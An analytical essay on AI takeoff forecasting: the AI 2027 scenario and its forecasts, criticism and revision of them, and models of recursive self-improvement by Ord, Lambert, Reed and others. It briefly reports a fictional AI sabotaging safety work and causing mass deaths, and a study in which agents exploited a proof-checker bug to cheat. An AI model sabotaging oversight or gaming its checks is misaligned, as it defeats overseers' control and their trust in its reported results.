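Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, summarises its plot in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research. By early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's software research 1.5 times as fast. In early 2027 it can do nearly all the company's coding, and China steals a copy. Research speeds up over the following months, and staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety work. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down.

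The scenario has two endings. In the ending the team thought more likely, the race continues, the AI builds successors that share its goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design and narrowly keeps control.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the forecasts turn a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". Lifland's account of the team's work suggests that the story was less closely based on the forecasts. Its dates roughly matched lead writer Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the project began in 2024. The coding and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. They influenced the spacing of some events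 but mostly served to explain the team's reasoning. They are therefore better evidence that the writers checked whether their story was plausible than that they derived it from a calculation.

### From time horizons to a superhuman coder

The coding forecast relies on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, then measures how often an AI succeeds at the same tasks. An AI with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds, on average, at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes, though the AI may finish much faster. Time horizon is a doubtful measure of intelligence, but forecasters could extrapolate from its trend.

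Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, extended the trend to a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has human research engineers, and each copy would complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The main calculation has six steps:

1. Start with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in March 2025.
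2. Assume that the horizon first doubles in about 4.5 months. METR had found a doubling time of 7 months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024.
3. Decide whether later doublings take equally long. Lifland gave a 45% chance that they do, a 45% chance that each takes 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each takes 10% more.
4. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's central guess was 10 years and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months.
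5. Add about four months to make the coder cheap and fast enough, and subtract about one because companies have better models than they release.
6. Shorten the result to allow for AI's growing help with research.

A second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems. The forecasters guessed when AI would match the best humans on it, then added time for the difficulties of real work, such as huge codebases and vague instructions. *Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at listing such difficulties in advance and tend to discover more once AI has overcome the first ones.

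The table gives the median year for a superhuman coder. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed the combined view of three professional forecasters.

| Method | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | 2027 | 2027 | none |
| RE-Bench and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

All three overall judgements were later than 2027, and Lifland's 80% range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch warned that working within a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

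### From a coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario, and that nobody adds computing power for training. It then estimates how long people would need to reach each later milestone without help from AI, and how much AI would speed them up.

| Milestone | Speed of software research, compared with humans alone | Years humans alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
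|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence at all cognitive tasks | 2,000 times | none | April 2028 |

At five times human speed, the first four years of research would take almost ten months. But AI keeps improving, and if the speed-up rises exponentially from 5 to 25, those four years take about five months. By the same calculation for the other two steps, all 118 years of human research take about ten months. The simulation gives a slightly longer takeoff because it draws each input from a wide range.

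Some of the ranges are very wide, such as the 80% range for humans alone on the last step, which runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland based the speed-ups on their own judgement and surveys of AI researchers. Their 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

### A curve that reaches infinity

A computational physicist examined the code of the coding forecast and published a long critique. His main target was the curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, the one after that 3.65, and so on. Even an infinite number of these doublings takes only

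4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

so the time horizon becomes infinite about the end of 2028. In terms of the growth equation, this is singular growth with p at about 1.15.

The starting horizon doesn't appear in the calculation, and the table shows how little it matters. The table's figures leave out the adjustments in steps 5 and 6 and count 2,000 working hours as a year.

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Doublings | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each takes 10% less |
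|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 second | 10 years | 26.1 | 117 months | 42 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

An AI that starts with a time horizon 60 billion times shorter reaches a 10-year horizon only eight months later. When someone ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, but the median moved to 2035 because many runs use a different curve.

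This curve depends heavily on the 10% figure. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months instead of 45. Yet the original simulation fixed the figure at 10% in every run that used this curve.

The physicist also fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. The curves fitted about equally well, so the data could not determine which to use, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Even the runs that Lifland and Jurkovic called exponential grew faster than exponentially, because step 6 sped them up. A graph that the team had circulated as its prediction did not come from the model.

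### The reply and the repairs

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes and agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, but they still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility. Lifland calculated that the chance would stay above 10% even if the model didn't assume that the doubling time would shrink. Like Davidson, they defended publishing a rough model so that others could correct it, and they argued that a model limited to factors with good data would leave out important ones.

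AI 2027 argues that each doubling of AI's time horizon should take less time than the last because long tasks have a lot in common. Someone who can manage a 100-year project needs few new skills for a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks may require many. Lifland added on AXRP that AI should eventually beat the best humans at tasks of any length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, which steady exponential growth can never produce.

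This is a reasonable argument that doubling times will shrink at some point, but it doesn't show that each will be 10% shorter than the last or that they have already started to shrink. Lifland said he had set the 10% figure crudely because it seemed "roughly reasonable". When asked whether someone with different intuitions could just as legitimately put the infinite horizon in 2045, he said that depending on intuition was unavoidable until forecasters agree on a better trend.

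The team also found errors in step 6. In one worked example, AI halfway to a superhuman coder was supposed to make research 1.87 times as fast, but a bug in the code made it 3.06 times as fast. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the bug shifted the median by about nine months. A more basic error was assuming that if AI doubles the speed of research, software will improve twice as fast indefinitely, which neglects the diminishing returns in Jones's equation.

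A first revision in May 2025 added uncertainty about the 10% figure and moved Lifland's medians from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. In December the team replaced both forecasts with a single model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model links time horizons to effective compute instead of calendar time, so the trend can slow when investment slows. It also treats coding separately from "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Because the compute bottleneck limits the gains from faster coding, a very fast takeoff would depend mainly on research taste.

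The new model has its own version of the threshold at r = 1. Suppose that making software ten times as efficient improves research taste enough to multiply research effort by 10^M, and that the next tenfold gain requires 10^β times as much cumulative research. If M is greater than β, better taste alone can make progress accelerate. With Lifland's median estimates, it can't, since each doubling of AI's contribution takes 20% longer than the last. In the original takeoff forecast, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. But doublings get faster in 38% of the new simulations, and growing computing power can still produce a fast takeoff in some of the other simulations.

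### Assumptions and parameter ranges

With median inputs and shrinking doublings, the old time-horizon model put the superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one puts it in December 2031. AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference:

- Changes to how AI speeds up research before the superhuman coder arrives account for about two years.
- Including the computing power needed for experiments accounts for about one year.
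- Slower projected growth in computing power and staff accounts for about one year.
- New estimates of other inputs, mostly for the time-horizon trend, account for about one year.

About three of the five years therefore came from changing how the model represents research, including fixing the bug, not from new estimates of its inputs.

This supports an earlier complaint from some readers that the original forecasts depend largely on a few assumptions, such as whether software improvements alone can cause an explosion and whether AI could rapidly expand chip production. They wanted these assumptions at the front of the public write-up, not in an appendix. Someone who sees pages of carefully chosen ranges may debate the ranges and never question the assumptions.

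A member of the team conceded that they had not written for sceptics with detailed objections to the whole framework, and shared the worry that pages of numbers might impress people too much. But he denied that the model assumed a software explosion, pointing out that many of its simulations don't contain one. His answer is fair for the takeoff forecast, where more than a tenth of the simulations fail to reach superintelligence by 2100. It works less well for the shrinking-doublings curve, which, with a typical starting pace, always produced an infinite horizon within a few years. Kokotajlo later wrote that, at this stage, disputes about how to model takeoff matter more than evidence about parameter values.

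### Why a detailed story is less likely to be true

Adding details to a story can't make the whole story more likely to be true. If a scenario contains ten developments, each with an 80% chance of happening given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Yet details make events easier to picture, and people often judge a specific story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

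Lifland accepts that vague claims are more likely to be true than specific ones. For example, he recalled that the team put the probability of the AI goals in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. They chose specific goals anyway because any precise guess would be unlikely to be right.

Choosing the most likely event at every step would not solve the problem. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of occurring each month, the most likely outcome in any given month is that none occurs, but the chance of at least one over three years is 67%. A scenario without any would therefore be misleading. Lifland thought that *AI 2027* probably contained too few extraordinary events.

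Writing out the details can also expose gaps in a plan. The team tried to write a hopeful ending in which solving the safety problem took longer than a few months. They couldn't find a believable way for governments and companies to hold back that long, so they settled for an ending in which people get lucky. Someone who recommends a long pause in general terms might never notice this difficulty. Finding such gaps is a good reason to write scenarios, but it doesn't make any particular scenario more probable.

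### Grading the scenario

Specific claims are also easier to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened, and concludes that progress on the quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

If the whole scenario ran at 65% of its original speed from April 2025, the superhuman coder would arrive around March 2028 instead of March 2027, and superintelligence around May 2029 instead of December 2027. This is only a rough guide, because the 65% figure averages very different results. AI companies' revenue grew faster than predicted. The score for AI's effect on research speed was very low, but a reply published on Second Thoughts attributes this mostly to a lower estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. A year of ordinary progress also can't test the feedback loop that drives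 the scenario's 2027 events.

The forecast dates have since moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), made the team's forecasts slightly earlier. It also drew on AI's effect on productivity and on company revenue, whereas the earlier model had relied on time horizons. By then the team had published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Lifland had described it beforehand as partly a recommendation, in which the American government acts as the team hoped it would.

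The team needed other evidence because time horizons are becoming hard to measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Kokotajlo had worried that METR might have to give up measuring them by 2027, leaving nobody able to tell whether horizons were doubling at a steady rate or heading for infinity. The two curves stay close for a long time. After eighteen months, a steady 4.5-month doubling time gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours, while shrinking doubling times give about 7 hours. Uncertainty about the initial doubling time could easily hide that difference.

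## Objections from how AI laboratories train models

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* estimate how much AI will speed up research. Some critics think a closer look at how laboratories build models would rule out a fast takeoff, even if AI did nearly all of the coding.

An early version of this objection concerns self-modification. In his writing on recursive self-improvement in the 2000s, Yudkowsky imagined a "seed AI" that understood its own design. The crucial step was giving it the task "redesign your own cognitive algorithms", a line the AI researcher Nathan Lambert quotes in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). The AI would read its source code, find a clumsy part, write a better one and run the new version at once. The improved AI would then find further improvements.

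Today's models don't have source code in this sense. A language model consists mostly of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts little by little until the model performs well. The same weights store both knowledge and reasoning skills, so an AI that changed some of them to get better at algebra could not easily tell what else it had changed. Developers who want a much better model usually train a new one, and Eth and Davidson point out that this training can occupy a large data centre for several months.

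Defenders of the feedback loop answer that the weights are like a compiled program, the file a computer produces from a programmer's source code. The equivalent of the source code is everything used to make the weights, such as the network's design, the training program and the data, and an AI can edit all of these. If they are right, the loop is still possible but slower than Yudkowsky imagined, because each round of major improvement now includes a training run.

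### How AI helps to build its successors

AI already contributes to this process in several ways. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes some that came up at a July 2025 workshop between employees of leading AI companies and outside experts. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Google DeepMind, adds others.

- **Code.** AI writes programs and finds bugs. One machine-learning researcher at the workshop said that, on well-chosen tasks, models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. But Toner and colleagues also cite a study in which AI tools slowed some programmers down.
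- **Data.** Models filter training data and grade answers, work that used to require human judgement.
- **Training methods.** Many models now learn by trial and error in "environments", which are practice tasks with a way of scoring the result. An employee of one company was using AI to generate about a thousand of them, far more than he could have made himself.
- **Experiments.** Agents can change a small training program, run it and keep the changes that reduce the model's errors. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, popularised this with a project called autoresearch.
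- **Chip design.** AI has found improvements to circuits for chips in production.

Data can also form a loop of its own. A model that thinks about a problem for a long time often finds a better answer than it would have given immediately. Developers can train the next model on these answers, so that it reaches them faster and can use its thinking time to go further. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, became superhuman in this way, by learning to predict the results of its own searches. But in a game, the rules determine who won. Genewein and colleagues warn that models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can stop improving or get worse.

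### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert agrees that AI is becoming central to AI research. But he argues in his Interconnects essay that a runaway loop also requires models that can keep improving themselves, bigger improvements with each generation, and a process that does not lose efficiency as it continues. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, and calls the result "lossy self-improvement".

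AI is best at research with a single clear score, which limits how much it can speed up model development. An agent can lower a model's error on a test without making the model more useful to users. Lambert says that over 90% of the challenge in post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a capable assistant, is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which he considers a very different skill from improving one number. He remembers the excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, software that searched for better network designs automatically, but says it never changed his job.

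Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents at once. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Lambert thinks that AI managers will soon face the same difficulty, and that copies of similar models will tend to suggest similar solutions. Genewein and colleagues are less sure, because an AI manager might communicate directly with every member of a huge organisation, without the layers of management that slow human companies down. They leave open whether a group of near-identical models can gain as much from working together as a group of different specialists.

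Finally, people decide who gets computing power. Lambert doubts that executives will let AI systems spend billions of dollars on experiments without supervision, though he doesn't consider this a large source of friction. The friction would probably shrink if AI systems proved useful as researchers, because a company could recover the cost of their experiments through cheaper and better models.

Lambert predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. In his view, the field has advanced through a series of S-shaped curves, each of which feels exponential at the start. Developers built much larger models in 2023, and by 2025 they had taught models to reason at length. Now they are using AI to improve the whole process of building models. He expects this to bring large gains in 2026, but he doubts that AI will discover the next new approach when these gains run out.

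This prediction is hard to test because Lambert doesn't say what would grow linearly. The same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another, as with chess ratings. He more clearly rules out a sudden acceleration, though he still expects "socially destabilizing changes" within a few years.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Lambert illustrates the limits of parallel work with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If AI makes a share x of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

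overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − x) + x / s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, only five times as fast.

| Share of work AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share goes 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
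|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

Takeoff modellers already account for this arithmetic. The last column matches the lower limit in Davidson's 2023 model, and *AI 2027* assigned its largest speed-ups only to AI that could do all of the research. The dispute with Lambert is therefore mostly about how long it will take to automate the remaining work.

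In the table, a tenfold speed-up on 80% of the work makes the whole 3.6 times faster. Making AI ten times faster again on that same 80% raises the overall speed-up only to 4.8, while extending the original tenfold speed-up to 95% of the work raises it to 6.9. An observer who sees AI getting faster at coding therefore learns little about takeoff without knowing whether AI is also taking over the other tasks.

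Toner and colleagues found that experts at the workshop made different assumptions about how much of the work AI would take over. Some expected it to take over every task eventually. This could lead progress either to accelerate sharply or to level off. Others expected people to keep certain tasks, which would limit the overall speedup, as in Amdahl's law. Progress may also keep creating new kinds of work that only people can do, in which case research could go very fast with people still central to it.

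New evidence may not settle the matter. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, someone expecting slow progress could blame a lack of general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict rapid improvement once developers fixed them. Similarly, rapid automation of coding could mean that the remaining tasks will soon be automated too, or that AI is finishing the tasks that were unusually easy to specify and check.

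### The Goodhart singularity

Lambert's objections mainly concern whether AI research will speed up. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) asks what would follow if AI companies fully automated that research. He argues that AI might become extremely good at AI research without soon becoming good at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

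Reed starts from the claim that AI, like people, gets good at what it can practise. Programmers have left an enormous record of their work online in the form of code. For most other jobs, the internet contains advice and commentary but not the steps of the work. Reed compares learning such a job from text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He finds that the language model Claude writes well about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

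A common reply is that better algorithms will let AI learn from much less data. Reed answers that even a huge improvement in data efficiency is useless where the relevant data don't exist. He doubts, for example, that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

Reed sees two problems with using simulation to fill the gap. First, AI researchers in a data centre could not tell whether a simulation of an unfamiliar job was realistic, so they might produce a model that excelled only in the simulation. He cites evidence from SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Second, some information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody knows exactly what customers will pay for a new product before someone offers it to them, and Reed suspects that even a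 very intelligent simulator couldn't work this out.

Reed concludes that AI will need to work throughout the economy, or in businesses that AI companies build for themselves, before it can master most jobs. This would take time and happen in public. He admits that his claims are bombastic and that some are guesses.

Genewein and colleagues support his worry about scores, listing evaluation among the main obstacles to progress beyond human level. They describe a study in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents began using the same trick. Some agents reported it and organised a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to check, so a loop that relied on automatic scores for business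 strategy or diplomacy would probably go wrong more often.

Recent achievements also fit Reed's picture fairly well. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, translated 500,000 lines of software into another programming language, and produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs a computer can check. Computers can check much of the work in all of these cases. But the Linux example also shows why Reed's argument is only partly reassuring, since an AI that excelled only at tasks that can be scored automatically could still break into computers on a large scale.

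The weakest part of the argument concerns learning on the job. A new employee arrives with no data about the company and becomes useful within months. AI could do the same if researchers found a good enough learning method, and it might then need only a short period of real work. Reed replies that researchers couldn't recognise such a method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But they could hide some fields from a model during training and measure how quickly it learned them later. This test would be imperfect because the hidden fields would still be ones with good data, though it would be a better target than a fixed set of exam questions.

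### Which frictions the models already include

Users of abstract models can reply that a model doesn't need to list every obstacle, because an obstacle changes the forecast only by changing the strength of the feedback. If an obstacle lowers the returns to research, r, from 3 to 2, progress still accelerates, but a fall from 1.2 to 0.9 would prevent an explosion.

Eth and Davidson's estimates of r already reflect many obstacles, because they come from research by people, who run pointless experiments, struggle with complicated systems and argue about budgets. These obstacles slowed the progress that the estimates are based on, so a further deduction would count them twice.

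Even without a runaway loop, the speed-up could be large. If AI made research five times as fast and the gain stopped there, ten years of progress would take two. Eth and Davidson also consider a case in which the first doubling of software efficiency takes three days and r is 0.9. Progress slows from the start, yet the first year brings about as much progress as five years at the current rate.

This reply answers most of the objection about source code, because the growth equation requires only that better AI produce more research, whether an AI edits itself or trains a successor. But r doesn't include the months a training run takes, which Eth and Davidson treat as a separate obstacle.

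The reply also answers Lambert's general point that AI systems become harder to improve as they get more complicated. r measures these falling returns, and Lambert offers no estimate that would put it below 1. The historical data also reflect the effects of office politics, though not those of a fixed supply of computing power.

Lambert's doubts about parallel agents are harder to dismiss. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort, but nobody has measured it for thousands of AI agents doing research together. Researchers can estimate it only from people, who differ from one another more than copies of a model do. Suppose λ is 0.7 for people and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.5. Then r is 1.4 and progress accelerates. If λ were only 0.4 for AI, r would be 0.8 and progress would not accelerate. Eth and Davidson expect λ to be higher for AI than for people, because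 copies can share information more easily.

Past data cannot resolve the bottleneck objection either, because the threshold at r = 1 applies only if AI does all of the research. If people had to keep doing a fixed fifth of it, and their number stayed the same, AI could multiply the speed of research by at most five. In the growth equation, this would raise k but leave p at its value for human researchers, which is below 1 if ideas get harder to find. Research could still become much faster, but the speed-up would not lead to further speed-ups.

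Misleading scores also remain a problem. Eth and Davidson in principle measure an improvement in AI's abilities by how much it helps with further AI research, but most of their estimates come from fixed tests, such as image recognition. If AI learned to raise its scores without becoming a better researcher, these estimates would overstate the feedback.

Reed could accept everything in the reply, including an r well above 1, and still deny that general superintelligence would soon follow. A model with a single measure of capability can't represent his view, which needs at least two measures, one for AI research and one for other work. Suppose teaching an AI to run a warehouse takes three months of research and nine months of trials in real warehouses. Instant research would cut the total only from twelve months to nine. To go much faster, the AI would have to learn more from each trial or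 practise in a realistic simulation.

Toner and colleagues suggest measuring both possibilities. If AI needed less and less data to learn unfamiliar jobs as laboratories automated more of their research, or if skills learned in simulations worked well outside them, Reed's argument would be much weaker. If AI research sped up while the time needed to master other jobs barely changed, a takeoff model with only one measure of capability would be misleading about most of the economy.

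## Ord's 2026 model: adding the time each round of improvement takes

The growth equation assumes that an AI does better research as soon as it improves, however slightly. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test a new system before each improvement arrives. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord asks what happens if every round of improvement takes some time. He finds that growth can still outpace every exponential, but that singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, becomes much harder.

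### Between exponential and singular growth

The growth equation misleads even before anyone adds a delay. It raises capability to a power p, so growth is exponential if p is exactly 1 and singular if p is even slightly higher. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* replaces the power with any function f of capability:

A′ = f(A)

Each small gain dA then takes a time of dA / f(A). Adding up these times gives the time needed to reach infinity:

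t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

Growth is singular if f(A) is always positive and this total is finite. The total is 1 if f(A) = A² and capability starts at 1. If f(A) = A log A, the total is infinite, so capability never reaches infinity, although it eventually overtakes every exponential. Starting from 2, capability reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four.

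Ord suggests how such an equation might arise. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A because researchers learn a little from one another. Kurzweil had earlier given a similar argument, and preferred this form partly because it avoids infinity. But small changes to the equation change the kind of growth. With A × (log A)², growth reaches infinity in finite time, and duplicated effort could easily slow growth to an exponential or less. Ord says the A × log A case would matter little if improvement were continuous.

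### Improvement in rounds

A microphone placed too close to its own speaker produces a howl, and the volume rises in steps. Each step lasts as long as the sound takes to travel from the speaker back to the microphone, about a tenth of a second at 30 metres. People rarely hear the steps, so a smooth curve describes the howl well enough. In AI research, the equivalent step is a round of improvement, which can take months or years.

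To model this, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds f(A) once per round:

A(next round) = A + f(A)

With f(A) = A² and a starting capability of 1, successive rounds in the step-by-step version raise capability to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. If each round takes one unit of time, the continuous version reaches infinity at the end of the first round, when the step-by-step version has only reached 2. Capability in the continuous version is already 2 halfway through that round and is rising four times as fast as at the start, whereas in the step-by-step version the original system does all the work until the round ends.

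A function that grows faster than A² would not help. Only finitely many rounds fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount.

Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Yudkowsky's example of Fermi's reactor had shown how much this length matters. The essay *Why AI may not foom* objected that comparing AI to the reactor offers little insight into how long AI would take to improve itself.

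Rounds can also get shorter. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and Aₙ the capability at the end of it. According to the theorem in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth is singular if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and Aₙ grows without bound

Ord names the first condition after Zeno, the Greek philosopher known for puzzles about completing infinitely many steps in a finite time. Both conditions are necessary, so exceeding one by a huge margin can't make up for failing the other.

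In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies capability by 2^A. The total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, has no limit, so growth is not singular. In another, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to capability. The total time is about 100.6 units, while the total gain has no limit, so growth is singular.

The same examples show how little the distinction can matter in practice. Suppose both processes start at 1 and the unit of time is a year. The first reaches 2,048 after one year and ten months, and three months later it reaches a number with 620 digits. The second takes a century to reach about 500. A government would have far more reason to fear the first process, even though it never reaches infinity.

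### Solomonoff's machine with a shortest possible round

Solomonoff's machine meets both conditions. Its doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, which adds up to 4 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the speed doesn't have to double each round. Growth with the square of the number of rounds is enough, but growth in proportion to the number of rounds is too slow.

Ord thinks rounds of improvement are very unlikely to keep shrinking towards zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology might take decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI can redesign the software tools around itself in seconds, but he expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

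The table applies a shortest possible round to Solomonoff's machine. It counts only completed doublings, and the minimum lengths are made up.

| Shortest possible round | Speed after 4 years | Speed after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | infinite | infinite |
| 1 month | 64 times | about 262,000 times |
| 3 months | 32 times | 512 times |
| 6 months | 16 times | 64 times |
| 2 years (rounds never get shorter) | 4 times | 4 times |

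Any minimum length for a round removes the infinity, but how long that minimum is greatly affects what happens next. Once rounds stop getting shorter, the machine's speed grows exponentially. Ord considers a similar course plausible for AI. Progress would start at the pace of human research, accelerate as AI shortened the rounds, continue exponentially at a much faster pace, and then level off. It might level off well before AI reached the limits of intelligence, for example because silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data held it back.

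Generation time is different from doubling time. In the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1806, every round takes the same amount of time, but the fourth contains more than five doublings and the next would contain nearly eleven. A shrinking doubling time therefore shows that growth is faster than exponential, but not that the rounds are getting shorter.

### What an infinite score would mean

A change of scale can turn exponential growth into linear growth, as chess ratings showed, but singular growth is less sensitive to the choice of scale. If capability reaches infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm. Ord concludes that modellers can look for a singularity without first deciding whether capability or its logarithm is the right measure.

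Some pairs of scales do disagree, however. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. A system that averages 10 hours between failures will complete about 90% of one-hour tasks without failing. With an average of 100 hours it will complete about 99%, and with 1,000 hours about 99.9%. An infinite time between failures would only mean a success rate of 100%. Ord compares this to Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which contained an infinity at the edge. Physicists needed decades to establish that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates.

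METR's time horizon is a similar measure. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the sort of computer work METR tests. It might still be bad at learning from experience or having original ideas, and another AI might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

This also reconciles the theorem with Lifland's argument that time horizons must eventually become infinite. The theorem assumes that capability is finite after every round. But a single ordinary round could remove the last cause of failure and turn a long time horizon into an infinite one. This change would be much less dramatic than a jump to infinity sounds.

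Ord also shares some of Reed's doubts. He thinks even unlimited computational efficiency might not make an AI better than people at everything, because performance may level off on tasks where no computer can check the answers.

### What early measurements can show

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines "self-sustaining acceleration" as a growth rate that rises with the level of technology while outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers, stay fixed. This happens when a 1% improvement in technology raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1%, which economists call an elasticity above 1.

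The test can detect acceleration, but it cannot show whether growth is singular. If f(A) = A^1.2, the elasticity is always 1.2 and growth is singular. If f(A) = A log A, the elasticity is 1 + 1/log A, which is also 1.2 when A is about 148, but growth never becomes singular. Someone who measured only around that level could not tell the two apart.

More generally, whether growth is singular depends on returns at every later level of capability, including levels nobody has reached. Ord therefore treats an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence of an explosion, and an elasticity below 1 as limited evidence against one. He also suggests tracking how the elasticity changes and how far generation times could fall. Suppose AI capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If this pattern continued, capability would never become infinite, but it would still rise about 310-fold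 in a year.

Even the simpler task of telling acceleration from steady exponential growth can take a long time. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, imagine an ideal observer who sees every improvement as it arrives, knows the initial pace and knows exactly how strong any acceleration would be. They illustrate their model with estimates of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give an r of about 1.39. Suppose the observer accepts a 5% chance of error in either direction. If each improvement raises capability by 1%, the observer needs about 130 improvements by their approximate formula, and 60% of the expected time to infinity would remain at that point. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs only about eight, but only around a tenth of the time would remain. Real observers know much less, so they would need more evidence.

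### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats delay as one of four quantities that shape the feedback loop:

- **Gain (a)** is how strongly an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later AI research.
- **Closure (χ, or chi)** is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system. It can be high even if people remain involved.
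- **Hardening (σ, or sigma)** is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult. It has nothing to do with the elasticity of substitution that Whitfill and Wu call σ.
- **Delay (τ, or tau)** is how long an improvement takes to feed back into research.

The first three determine a "recursive reproduction number":

R = χ × a / σ

The effects of a small improvement grow from round to round if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Suppose the gain is 3 and hardening is 2. R is then 0.75 if half the gain gets through and 1.35 if 90% does. A company could therefore raise R above 1 by testing and adopting AI's ideas more efficiently, without a more capable model.

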